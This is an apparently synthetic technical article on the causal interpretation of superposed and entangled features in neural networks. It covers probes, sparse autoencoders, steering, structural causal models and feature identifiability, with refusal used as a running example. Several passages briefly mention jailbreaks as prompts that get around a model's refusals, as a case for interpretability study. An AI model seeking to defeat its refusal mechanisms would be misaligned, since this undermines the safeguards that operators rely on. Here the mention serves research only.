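# Causal interpretation of superposed and entangled features in neural networks

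## Overlapping features and hidden common causes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what information about an input is encoded in a trained neural network's internal numbers, and how that information shapes the output. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, appear to encode far more properties of a text than they have separate places to store them. The encodings therefore overlap, and changing one may disturb others. The theory of causality has tools for describing variables that vary together because something left out of the description influences them both. How well those tools apply to the inside of a neural network is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some vocabulary from both fields.

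### Activations, features and directions

A language model passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers treat this list as a vector h with m entries, one per neuron, or equivalently as a point in m-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". It has a value for every input, usually zero when the property is absent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write the hidden vector as a weighted sum:

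h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here f lists the values of d features, and W is a matrix with one column per feature. The column w₁ is feature 1's direction, the vector along which the network represents that feature's value. A researcher can look up W in a toy network, but nobody knows W for a language model, where the equation is a hypothesis (the linear representation hypothesis) that can hold only approximately.

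To read feature 1 back out of h, one projects h onto w₁. If all directions have length one, the readout is

f₁ + (w₁·w₂)f₂ + (w₁·w₃)f₃ + …

The terms after the first are interference, the part of the readout that comes from other features. Interference is zero when the feature directions are perpendicular. But an m-dimensional space can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so when there are d > m features, some of their directions must overlap. For unit-length directions, the squared overlaps summed over all ordered pairs of distinct directions are at least d(d − m)/m.

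Three features in a plane show how overlap can lose information. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2, and their values are zero or positive. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference, and recovery is exact. If all three features are active at the same strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The arrangement works only because features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

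In superposition, a layer stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Whether a feature is recoverable depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension with h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU decoder decodes positive h as feature 1 and negative h as feature 2, and is wrong only when both are active. It accounts for about 95 percent of each feature's variance when p = 0.05, and approaches 100 percent as p shrinks. The best linear decoder accounts for 50 percent for any p.

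Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons are common. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, in which short explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would something much more harmless. Take two features that sit neatly on two neurons and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular, there is no interference, and rotating back restores the tidy picture. Neuron responses depend on the choice of axes; the inner products between feature directions do not. (There are other routes to polysemanticity without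 superposition, such as one neuron that stores a blend of two correlated features.)

### Overlap, correlation and entanglement

Researchers use the word "entanglement" for at least three different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Two features can rise and fall together because their directions overlap, as just described, or because they are correlated in the data. French texts mention Paris more often than English ones do, so the features for French and Paris rise and fall together even if the network stores them along perpendicular directions. This correlation limits what anyone can learn from recordings of the network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of sentiment and topic in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. If every natural change in the data alters both, a method that learns from those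 changes will not recover either one separately.

It makes sense to call two features entangled only when changing one also changes the value or the effect of the other. Entanglement in this sense describes what happens under an edit, and neither geometry nor correlation is enough to determine it. In the example of three directions in the plane, a researcher might add w₂ to h to switch feature 2 on while feature 1 is active at value 1. The readout of feature 1 then falls from 1 to 1/2, and feature 2 reaches only 1/2 instead of 1. If no feature had been active beforehand, the same edit would have set feature 2 to 1 and the ReLU would have kept the others at zero, even though the directions overlap just as much.

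Features can also be entangled without overlapping. Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal only if a prompt both asks for instructions and concerns a dangerous subject. Even if these two features lie along perpendicular directions and are statistically independent, erasing one removes the other's effect on refusal.

### Causal models with something left out

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and a rule for computing each one from its direct causes and a background term. The background terms represent whatever the model does not explain, and they have a probability distribution. An intervention on a variable replaces its rule with a constant and leaves all the other rules unchanged.

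*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the definitions with two dice that nobody sees. An observer learns only their sum X and their difference Y. Ordinarily the difference is zero with probability 1/6. If the observer learns that the sum is 2, the difference must be zero, because both dice show 1. But if someone falsifies the reported sum so that X reads 2, the probability that Y is zero stays at 1/6. The sum carries information about the difference without influencing it. The dice are hidden common causes, meaning unobserved variables that influence two or more observed ones.

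Their medical example, also invented, shows that the error can reverse a conclusion. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, which no one records. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe a drug to patients who have it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Among patients who take it, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who do not, so the drug looks highly effective. But survival would be 25 percent if everyone took the drug and 40 percent if no one did. Resistance affects both who gets the drug and who survives, so anyone relying on the raw comparison would mistake the effect of resistance for an effect of the drug.

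In a diagram, a single-headed arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A double-headed arrow, or bidirected edge, joins two variables that share a hidden common cause, so the diagram can leave that cause out. If the diagram omits blood pressure as well as resistance, a double-headed arrow joins the drug and survival, in addition to the ordinary arrow from drug to survival.

Models with these edges are called "semi-Markovian", a term with two meanings. A model is Markovian if the background terms of different variables are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. Bareinboim and colleagues use "semi-Markovian" for the wider class of models that have no causal loops but whose background terms may be shared or dependent in any way. *CausalProfiler* (2025), which generates test problems for causal machine learning, uses the term in the same broad sense. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *On the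 Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, use a stricter definition, in which each hidden variable has no causes and exactly two observed effects. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) uses the same restriction.

The two usages are closer than they look, because Tian and Pearl also describe how to convert any loop-free model with hidden variables into the strict form. A chain of hidden variables leading from one observed variable to another becomes an ordinary arrow, and a hidden variable that branches towards two observed ones becomes a bidirected edge. A hidden cause with three effects therefore becomes three bidirected edges. In a language model the number of edges grows quickly, since the language of a document may affect many features. A single hidden cause of 100 features would become 4,950 edges.

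In interpretability research, a middle layer's activations may predict very accurately whether a model will refuse a request, even if they don't cause the refusal. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier concept could be driving both. Suppose an early layer detects that a prompt resembles a known kind of harmful request. The middle layer carries a copy of that signal, but the signal causes the refusal through a path that bypasses the copy. The copy would then predict refusal perfectly, and erasing it would not affect the refusal. If the causal model contains only the copy and the refusal, the correct diagram connects them with a bidirected edge and no directed edge.

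"Hidden" has a weaker meaning here than in medicine. A common cause inside a network is hidden when the causal model omits it, perhaps because no one has found the feature yet. Every activation in the network can still be inspected, whereas nobody can go back and record the patients' resistance. Most of the randomness comes from outside the network, through the choice of prompt.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

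A probe is a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. The researcher runs labelled texts through the network, records a layer's activations, fits the probe, which can be as simple as a logistic regression, and tests it on new texts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says the method flourished between 2016 and 2019, when probes found many kinds of information in activations. But finding information in activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an early language model. Probes identified parts of speech with over 97 percent accuracy, yet removing the information they relied on had little effect on the model's ability to predict words. A probe can also score poorly when the information is present. In the one-dimensional example above, a linear probe never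 explains more than 50 percent of the variance, although both features can be recovered from the activations.

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that converts h into a long list of values, most of them zero, and rebuilds h as a sum of the corresponding directions from a learned dictionary. In effect it estimates both W and f. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of the values, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. The method builds on decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters. Quite different dictionaries can score about equally well, however, so a low error does not show that a dictionary contains the network's own features. Theorems that guarantee a unique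 answer need further assumptions. Standard evaluations do not always help either. Shi and colleagues report that, on several of them, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones.

Steering goes beyond observation by intervening on the model. A researcher adds αv to the activations while the model runs, where v is a chosen direction and α is the strength, and observes how the output changes as α varies. If refusals become more frequent as α grows, then v can be used to influence refusal. Joshi and colleagues would not yet call v the model's refusal variable, because the direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and steering may exploit a shortcut that the model never uses in its ordinary computation. They also cite cases in which a probe was accurate but steering along the same direction did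 not reliably change behaviour.

### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). Joshi and colleagues apply this scheme to refusal.

At the level of association, researchers test whether certain activations go along with refusing. If they do, researchers can decode refusal from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes the refusal.

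In an intervention, researchers overwrite the activations with chosen values, run the rest of the network, and compare refusal rates. If the rate changes, the intervention affects refusal on the prompts tested. Other pathways may also produce refusals, so this result does not identify a single refusal mechanism. The effect also may not hold under a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

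A counterfactual concerns one particular run. For example, if a jailbreak has made a model give a harmful answer, we can ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse the same prompt. The standard procedure is to infer the background conditions from the observed run, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. In the medical example, the same procedure shows that only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 90 percent of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. No trial can measure these figures directly, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

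Most interpretability methods provide evidence only of association or the effects of intervention. The last column below gives wording that Joshi and colleagues think implies a higher level of causal evidence than the method provides.

| Method | What the researcher does | Level reached | Wording that claims more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predicts a label from recorded activations | Association | "The model encodes X" |
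| Sparse autoencoder | Rebuilds recorded activations from a sparse dictionary | Association | "The model represents X" |
| Ablation | Sets a component to zero or to its average | Intervention | "Necessary for the behaviour" |
| Activation patching | Overwrites an activation with one from another run | Intervention | "This is the circuit" |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations | Intervention | "Controls concept X" |

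Interchange interventions, a targeted form of patching, also belong at the level of intervention in their scheme.

A strict view of patching seems justified for features but not for raw activations. A prompt, unlike a patient, can go through the same process twice. With random sampling switched off, a researcher can rerun it with one activation altered and see what the output would have been, so for raw activations the network serves as its own structural causal model. But "had the honesty feature been off" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which other features stay as they were, and this is in doubt when feature directions overlap.

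In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 percent of 185 claims used language that could suggest a higher level than the method reached. The figure drops to 47 percent if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are allowed. Both figures are best read as "roughly half", because language models coded the claims under human oversight and their codes agreed only moderately. The study assessed only wording, and a loosely worded finding may still be sound.

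### Fitting activations and predicting edits

The question for overlapping features has two parts. Can a causal model with hidden common causes reproduce which features occur together in the recorded activations and how their readouts vary? And can the same model predict how the other features and the output change when a researcher changes one feature?

Fitting recorded feature values is much easier than predicting the effects of interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every structural causal model, at least when its variables take finitely many values, another model gives the same distribution over the observed variables but a different result for some intervention. When the observed variables depend on one another, it is easy to build such a model by having a single hidden variable drive all of them, with no arrows between them. This model can match any table of recorded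 feature values exactly, but it implies that setting one feature never affects another. A single edit to one feature that shifts a second therefore refutes it.

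## Mathematical argument: what a graph with hidden common causes can express

The three directions in the plane make a convenient test case, because anyone can check the activations and the effects of edits by hand. Let the three features be statistically independent, and let the layer have two neurons. The unit directions, 120 degrees apart, are

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

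Each pair has an inner product of −1/2, so the three readouts are

r₁ = f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2
r₂ = f₂ − f₁/2 − f₃/2
r₃ = f₃ − f₁/2 − f₂/2

The directions add up to the zero vector, so the readouts add up to zero whatever values the features take. If each feature is either off (0) or on (1), the layer behaves as follows.

| Features on | Activations of the two neurons | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
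| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1/2, 1, −1/2 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1/2, −1/2, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) | 1/2, −1, 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

Eight combinations of features produce only seven different activations. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features leaves the activations unchanged.

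### Three graphs for one layer

We can draw this layer with the features as unrecorded causes of the two neurons. Features 2 and 3 influence both neurons. Feature 1 influences only the first, because its direction lies along that neuron's axis. If we omit the features from the drawing, only the two neurons remain, joined by a bidirected edge. With the right weights, this hidden-parent graph reproduces the recorded activations exactly, because it contains the equations that generated them.

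The edge may still be undetectable from the recordings. Feature 2 pushes the neurons in opposite directions and feature 3 pushes them in the same direction, so if the features have equal variances, their contributions to the covariance cancel and the neurons are uncorrelated. If the features are also Gaussian, the neurons are independent, and the data contain no evidence of a common cause. If the features are not Gaussian, the neurons are dependent despite the zero correlation. In the table, the second neuron must be at 0 when the first is at 1, but cannot be at 0 when the first is at 0.5. In general, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian (the Darmois–Skitovich theorem). Features that are zero on most inputs are far from Gaussian, and methods for estimating feature directions from recordings exploit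 this.

The hidden-parent graph also correctly predicts that overwriting one neuron does not change the other, but it makes no prediction about the effect of changing a feature because it does not include the features.

Interpretability researchers mostly work with readouts, so a natural alternative takes r₁, r₂ and r₃ as the variables and joins each pair with a bidirected edge. Every pair of readouts has a correlation of −1/2 when the features have equal variances. Three independent hidden variables a, b and c of equal variance, one per edge, are enough to produce this:

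r₁ = a − b, r₂ = c − a, r₃ = b − c

These readouts have the right correlations, and they even sum to zero.

A readout graph that is "semi-Markovian" in the broad sense can match the whole joint distribution as well as the correlations. A graph that is semi-Markovian in the strict sense, with one independent hidden variable per edge, is more limited. Because the readouts always sum to zero, the strict version must have the form just given, apart from constants, so the averages of r₁²r₂ and r₁r₂², with each readout measured from its mean, have equal size and opposite signs. In the real layer, with identically distributed features, both averages equal −3/8 times the third central moment of a feature. The strict version can therefore match the real layer only if that moment is zero, but it is positive for a feature that is usually off and occasionally on.

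Standard tests of a graph would not detect this discrepancy. Tian and Pearl distinguish conditional independencies from functional constraints, two kinds of constraint that a model with hidden variables can place on data. They also give a systematic procedure for finding functional constraints. The readout graph implies neither kind because it has an edge between every pair of its three variables.

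A single edit is a much more decisive test. Adding d·w₁ to the activations changes the readouts by (d, −d/2, −d/2). The readout graph has no arrow leading out of r₁, so it predicts a change of (d, 0, 0). No activation vector could produce that change, because the changes in the three readouts must sum to zero and these sum to d.

Adding single-headed arrows between the readouts does not fix the graph. Since the same edit can start from any of the three directions, the arrows would have to run both ways between every pair. If the effects are linear, every arrow must have a strength of −1 to match all three edits. But then, once r₁ is set, the equations for r₂ and r₃ are r₂ = −r₁ − r₃ and r₃ = −r₁ − r₂, which are equivalent. The model therefore implies that r₂ and r₃ fall by a total of d, but does not determine how much each one falls.

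A third graph, the mixing graph, includes the features as explicit causes. Arrows run from f₁, f₂ and f₃ to the activations and from the activations to the readouts, with weights given by the three directions. In this graph, raising f₁ by d moves the activations by d·w₁ and the readouts by (d, −d/2, −d/2), as observed. The readouts of features 2 and 3 change although f₂ and f₃ do not. In a larger layer the overlaps can be much smaller than 1/2, which limits how far the other readouts move. The prediction extends to the model's output only if feature 1 affects the output entirely through this layer. If feature 1 also reaches later layers by another path, changing the activations is a different intervention from changing the feature in the text.

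The mixing graph has its own limitation, because it can describe the same edit in two ways. Since w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, adding w₁ is the same as subtracting w₂ and w₃. The graph can describe this edit as raising feature 1 by one or as lowering features 2 and 3 by one each. Both descriptions imply the same downstream effects, so no experiment on later layers can distinguish them. Choosing one requires a further assumption about which feature values are possible.

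### How sparsity helps

Sparsity can supply that assumption. All the feature vectors that produce a given activation differ only by a constant added to every entry. If values cannot be negative and at most two features are on at once, the smallest entry must be zero, and exactly one vector in the family qualifies. The decoder is simple:

fᵢ = (2/3)(rᵢ − the smallest readout)

When features 1 and 2 are on, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the formula returns 1, 1 and 0. A plain ReLU on the readouts would return 1/2, 1/2 and 0. It gives the right strengths only when at most one feature is on. If each feature is on independently with probability 0.05, more than one is on in about 0.7 percent of inputs, and all three are on in one in 8,000.

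Both parts of the assumption matter. If values could also be negative, (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) would produce the same activation, and recovery would be guaranteed only when one feature is active at a time. In general, for features of either sign, recovery is unique for up to s active features when every set of 2s directions is linearly independent.

Sparsity also makes the effect of many edits unambiguous. If a researcher adds w₁ when no feature is on, the result must be "feature 1 on", because features 2 and 3 cannot be at −1. But sparsity is a property of the network's normal inputs, and an edit can produce a combination of features outside that range. If features 2 and 3 are both on, the activations are (−1, 0), and adding w₁ brings them to zero. All three features are then on in the mixing graph, but none is on in the sparse decoder's output, and later layers receive the same vector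 as for an input with no features on.

### Variables that cannot be set independently

The trouble with readouts is an instance of a problem that philosophers of causation have discussed at length. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward proposes that variables in the same causal model should be independently fixable, meaning that it must be possible to set them all at once to any combination of values that each can take on its own. Variables fail this condition only if a combination is impossible for logical, mathematical, semantic or similar structural reasons, not if causal laws happen to prevent it. "Saying hello" and "saying hello loudly" fail because nobody can do the second without the first. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and the conductances of its ion channels pass, even though the channels are part of the membrane. Experimenters established this with a device that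 holds the voltage at a chosen level.

The two neurons in the example pass the test, but the three readouts fail it because no activation gives readouts of (1, 1, 1). Whether the features themselves pass depends on what "feature" means. If features are properties of a text, they pass, because someone can write a text that has all three. If they are quantities computed from the activations, they fail, and a better decoder does not necessarily help. The sparse decoder above always returns at least one zero. Three linear probes with on/off thresholds also fail, because each threshold is a straight line in the plane and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight on/off combinations can't occur.

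When variables cannot move separately, an instruction to change one of them may be incomplete. The standard example is total cholesterol, which includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) recounts that medical trials once gave conflicting results about whether raising total cholesterol increased or reduced heart disease, because different diets changed LDL and HDL in different proportions. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A medium total can mean high HDL with low LDL, which gives a 10 percent risk of heart disease, or low HDL with high LDL, which gives 80 percent. "Set total cholesterol to medium" therefore has no single effect. A randomised trial would still produce a number,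 but nothing in the trial would indicate that it depended on how the doctors had changed the total. In the same example, people who have a medium total without any intervention have a risk of about 61 percent, which differs from the risk under either way of setting it.

"Raise readout 1 by d" is incomplete in the same way. Adding d·w₁ changes the three readouts by (d, −d/2, −d/2). Adding a different vector changes them by (d, 0, −d), which leaves readout 2 fixed, and adding a third changes them by (d, −d, 0), which leaves readout 3 fixed. Suppose only feature 2 is on and a later component fires when readout 2 exceeds 3/4. With d = 1, all three edits give readout 1 the same value, but they bring readout 2 to 1/2, 1 and 0, so the component keeps firing only after the second edit.

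Spirtes and Scheines also give an example in which HDL causes a certain disease, but the usual methods of inference from observational data indicate that total cholesterol has no effect on it. Once the analysis allows for ambiguous manipulations, the correct answer becomes "can't tell". Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) found in *Variable Definition and Independent Components* that ill-defined variables can also lead standard search methods to the wrong graph. They propose detecting such variables by decomposing the data into statistically independent components.

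One formal remedy is to include the non-causal relation in the model. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends structural causal models with a list of allowed states and an operation that disconnects a variable from its causal equation. Its simplest example has temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the weather fixes the Celsius value at 35, setting the Fahrenheit value to 104 has no solution unless the modeller also disconnects the Celsius variable, which can then rise to 40. For the readouts, the constraint is r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 0. Setting r₁ while disconnecting r₃ describes the edit that holds r₂ fixed, and disconnecting r₂ instead describes the edit that holds r₃ fixed. If the modeller disconnects both, there are infinitely many solutions, and adding d·w₁ selects the one that changes the activations least. The ambiguity remains, but a researcher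 using this formalism has to specify which edit they mean.

### Fat-handed edits

An intervention is "fat-handed" if it affects the outcome by some route other than the variable it is supposed to change. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) takes the usual definition of an ideal intervention from Woodward's earlier work. An ideal intervention on X cuts X off from its other causes, affects the outcome Y only through X, and is independent of other causes of Y that bypass X. The second requirement rules out fat-handed interventions. Adding d·w₁ violates it if X is readout 1 and a later layer also uses readout 2. A change in the output might then have nothing to do with feature 1.

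Baumgartner used this requirement to argue against causation by higher-level properties. A mental state, for example, depends on a brain state, so nobody can change the mental state without also changing the brain state, which affects behaviour through a separate causal path. On this argument, ideal interventions on mental states are impossible, so there are no grounds for treating mental states as causes. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, present what they consider the strongest version of the argument and a new way to overcome it.

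Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that the argument rests on mistaken assumptions about what should be held fixed. The brain state realises the mental state, so it makes no sense to change one while holding the other constant. Dong notes that one can amend the definition of an ideal intervention so that a path through the variable's own physical basis no longer counts as a separate route. However, this amendment risks crediting a whole with effects that belong to its parts.

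The reply applies only partly to features. The activations are the physical basis of readout 1, so it makes no sense to require that they stay fixed while the readout changes. But readout 2 is not part of that basis, and a researcher can raise readout 1 while holding readout 2 fixed, though this changes readout 3 more. Because the researcher can choose which other readouts to disturb, it is reasonable to ask whether the disturbance, rather than feature 1, produced the result.

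A more useful reply is that the ambiguity matters only if it affects the outcome. Woodward requires that all, or nearly all, ways of setting a cause to a given value have the same effect. The temperature of a gas meets this requirement for its pressure, because a vast number of molecular arrangements have the same temperature and nearly all of them produce the same pressure. Spirtes and Scheines give a version of their cholesterol example in which heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Setting the total to medium then gives a 30 percent risk of heart disease however it is done, although the effect on other diseases remains ambiguous. Dong concludes more generally that whether an intervention is well defined depends on the outcome being considered.

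Researchers can test this in the two-neuron layer. Moving the activations at right angles to w₁ leaves readout 1 unchanged, raises one of the other readouts and lowers the other by the same amount. If the output stays the same, readout 1 is a well-defined cause of that output despite the overlap. If the output varies, the researcher must report the complete edit instead of just the value of readout 1. The same edit might have a well-defined effect on whether a model refuses a request but an ambiguous effect on the tone of its answer.

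### Deciding in advance what an edit is

A defender of the readout graph could still argue that adding d·w₁ was an intervention on all three readouts, because it changed all three. The graph does not imply that such an intervention would leave r₂ and r₃ unchanged, so the experiment does not refute it.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) explains why this defence is too easy. In an invented dialogue, a researcher believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will not affect A. A colleague does something that makes B equal 5, but A also changes. The researcher objects that he must have intervened on A too. She accepts an action as an intervention on B alone only when the result agrees with her prediction. By that standard, every causal model that fits the observational data passes every experiment, including a model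 with all its arrows reversed.

They also prove that the circularity is hard to avoid. It follows from four rules that each look reasonable:

- An action with exactly the effects that the model assigns to some intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
- What an action counts as does not depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
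- An action that creates dependencies the graph does not allow counts as no intervention at all.

We must drop at least one rule. One option is to drop the first and accept only interventions that set a variable without regard to its causes; Jørgensen and colleagues show that some models can then fail. For features, this means stating before the experiment that adding d·w₁ counts as raising feature 1 and nothing else. The mixing graph then makes a correct prediction, whereas the readout graph makes a wrong one under the corresponding convention that the edit raises only readout 1.

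### Determinism and the input as a common cause

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a neural network as a deterministic structural causal model in which the input is the only outside variable. The input and any intervention together determine every activation and output in this model.

The input is therefore a common cause of every activation, and researchers have a complete record of it. In medicine, such a record would be useful, because comparing patients who share the same value of a common cause removes the misleading association it produces. In a network, holding the input fixed removes all association between features, genuine as well as misleading, because each feature has only one value for a given prompt.

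Determinism also undermines the inference from data to graphs. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, states the two assumptions that this inference usually relies on. The causal Markov assumption is that, when there are no hidden common causes, each variable is independent of its non-effects given its immediate causes. The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no other independencies. A deterministic network trivially satisfies the Markov assumption, since every activation is constant once its immediate causes are known.

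The faithfulness assumption fails in the example because any two of the readouts r₁, r₂ and r₃ determine the third. Each readout is therefore independent of all three features given the other two readouts. A graph of the features and readouts has nine arrows, one from each feature to each readout. A search method that removes an arrow whenever it finds such an independence could remove all nine, even though they are all real.

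The usual defence of faithfulness is that violations require a coincidence. Spirtes and Scheines mention that, in several common families of models, violations occur only for a set of parameter values with probability zero. This defence may cover the uncorrelated neurons, where the cancellation depends on equal variances, although training does not choose weights at random and may favour symmetrical arrangements. It does not cover the readouts, because any three readouts from two neurons satisfy some linear relation, whatever their directions.

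To get variation back, a researcher can leave most of the input out of the model, for instance by recording only a text's language and topic. Anything else about the text that influences two features then becomes a hidden common cause. The resulting bidirected edge reflects the choice of prompts as well as the network. Suppose again that each feature is on independently in 5 percent of prompts, and that someone discards the prompts with no feature on, without changing the network or the mixing weights. Each feature is now on in 35 percent of the remaining prompts. Features 1 and 2 occur together in fewer than 2 percent of them, compared with about 12 percent if they were still independent.

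The other source of variation is intervention, in which a researcher holds the prompt fixed and varies the edit. This separates the effect of an activation from the effects of everything else in the input. But the activations can still move in only two dimensions, so three readouts cannot vary independently, however many times the experiment is repeated.

### Simplifying a graph and adding features to it

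A theory of superposed features must handle hidden common causes and more variables than dimensions. Englberger and Dhami (2025) address these two problems separately in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*. They use category theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how processes combine, to describe when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one.

Englberger and Dhami consider two ways of simplifying a graph with unobserved common causes. A modeller can merge two variables into one, or remove a variable and connect its causes directly to its effects. The modeller cannot remove a variable that influences two others, since that would erase a common cause. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for deciding, from a graph alone, when an observation can replace an intervention and when a variable can be ignored. Englberger and Dhami prove that any conclusion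 these rules yield on the simplified graph also holds for the detailed system. Their theorem generalises a 2023 result by Anand and colleagues, which covered only merging variables.

In the two-neuron layer, the theorem would let a modeller merge the neurons into one variable and reason about the effect of the whole layer on the output, even if hidden common causes influence both. It would not produce a graph of the three features, because the permitted steps only merge or remove variables. Superposition requires three variables, all spread over the same neurons, where the detailed graph has two. The theorem also takes the detailed graph as given, so it cannot show that a particular set of bidirected edges is correct.

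Two other examples concern superposition. In the first, two concepts lie along perpendicular directions in a plane, but the directions do not line up with the axes. Joint settings of the concepts still correspond one-to-one with activations, so a modeller only needs to change coordinates. In the second, three concepts share the plane. Their values form a three-dimensional space and the activations a two-dimensional one, so several joint settings must correspond to the same activation, as (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) do in the two-neuron layer.

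Englberger and Dhami suggest framing the aim of a sparse autoencoder as finding a causal model in which each concept again has its own variable and which stands in the right relation to the network. They do not prove that such a model exists for a given network, and they leave for future work the cases where the possible interventions do not match individual variables. They also do not extend the theorem about hidden common causes to three concepts in a plane, which a causal account of superposed features would need.

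Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, found that one of the framework's early propositions is false as stated. According to the proposition, each kind of intervention corresponds to a unique diagram. But for a graph in which X causes Y, two diagrams take a value of X and return a value of Y. One uses the given X, and the other discards it, generates a new X and uses that. Lorenz and Tull repair the definition, but the repaired version covers fewer cases than Englberger and Dhami intended. They criticize the definition of a faithful summary and not the do-calculus theorem, although the theorem's proof relies on the same construction.

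In one of the excluded cases, X and Y have a common cause that always has the same value. Because it never varies, X and Y are independent, and a simpler model with no common cause gives the right answer for every intervention on them. The repaired definition still rules out the simpler model, because the detailed diagram generates the common cause once and the simpler one, written out in full, generates it twice. A network running on one fixed prompt has the same structure, because the prompt influences every activation and never varies.

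## Recovering features and their causal relations from recorded activations

The mixing graph of the two-neuron layer correctly predicts the effects of edits because we chose its weights. In a language model, nobody knows the mixing weights, so a researcher who only records activations must infer from them the feature directions, the feature values and any causal relations between features.

A quantity is identifiable if the evidence fixes it uniquely, or up to harmless changes. For features, the harmless changes are reordering and rescaling, since recordings can't determine the features' order or units. Identifying features requires assumptions in addition to a good fit. For superposed features, the most important questions are whether these assumptions allow more features than dimensions and whether they allow hidden common causes.

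### Independent features in a nonlinear mixture

If an unknown nonlinear function mixes several independent factors, infinitely many sets of factors explain the data equally well. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, starts from this negative result and credits it to Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999 and Locatello and colleagues in 2019.

A short construction shows why it holds. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let the data be g(z₁, z₂) for some unknown function g. Suppose we rotate each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians, and a suitably altered g produces the same data from them. Yet each new coordinate mixes both of the old ones. The same construction works for other continuous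 distributions, because we can first transform each variable into a Gaussian.

Assuming that activations are a linear mixture of features, h = Wf, rules out swirls but not ordinary rotations. Both leave an isotropic Gaussian distribution unchanged, so recovering the features requires a second assumption.

### Non-Gaussian features and hidden causes

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent sources from their linear mixtures. In overcomplete ICA, the sources outnumber the recorded variables, as features do in superposition. A theorem that goes back to Kagan, Linnik and Rao in the 1970s covers this case. If the features are independent, none is Gaussian and no two directions are parallel, the distribution of h determines W up to the order and scale of its columns.

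The information comes from moments beyond the variance. For a direction u, the third central moment of the projection u·h is

κ₁(u·w₁)³ + κ₂(u·w₂)³ + κ₃(u·w₃)³ + …

where κᵢ is the third central moment of feature i, which is zero for a Gaussian. In the two-neuron layer with equally sparse features, the variance is the same in every direction, but this quantity peaks along the three feature directions.

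Overcomplete ICA can find the directions of superposed features even when it can't determine which features are active on a given input, because different feature vectors can produce the same h.

Hoyer, Shimizu and colleagues (2008), in *Estimation of Causal Effects Using Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, applied the same equation to causal models. Suppose x influences y with strength b, and a hidden cause u influences both:

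x = e₁ + a·u
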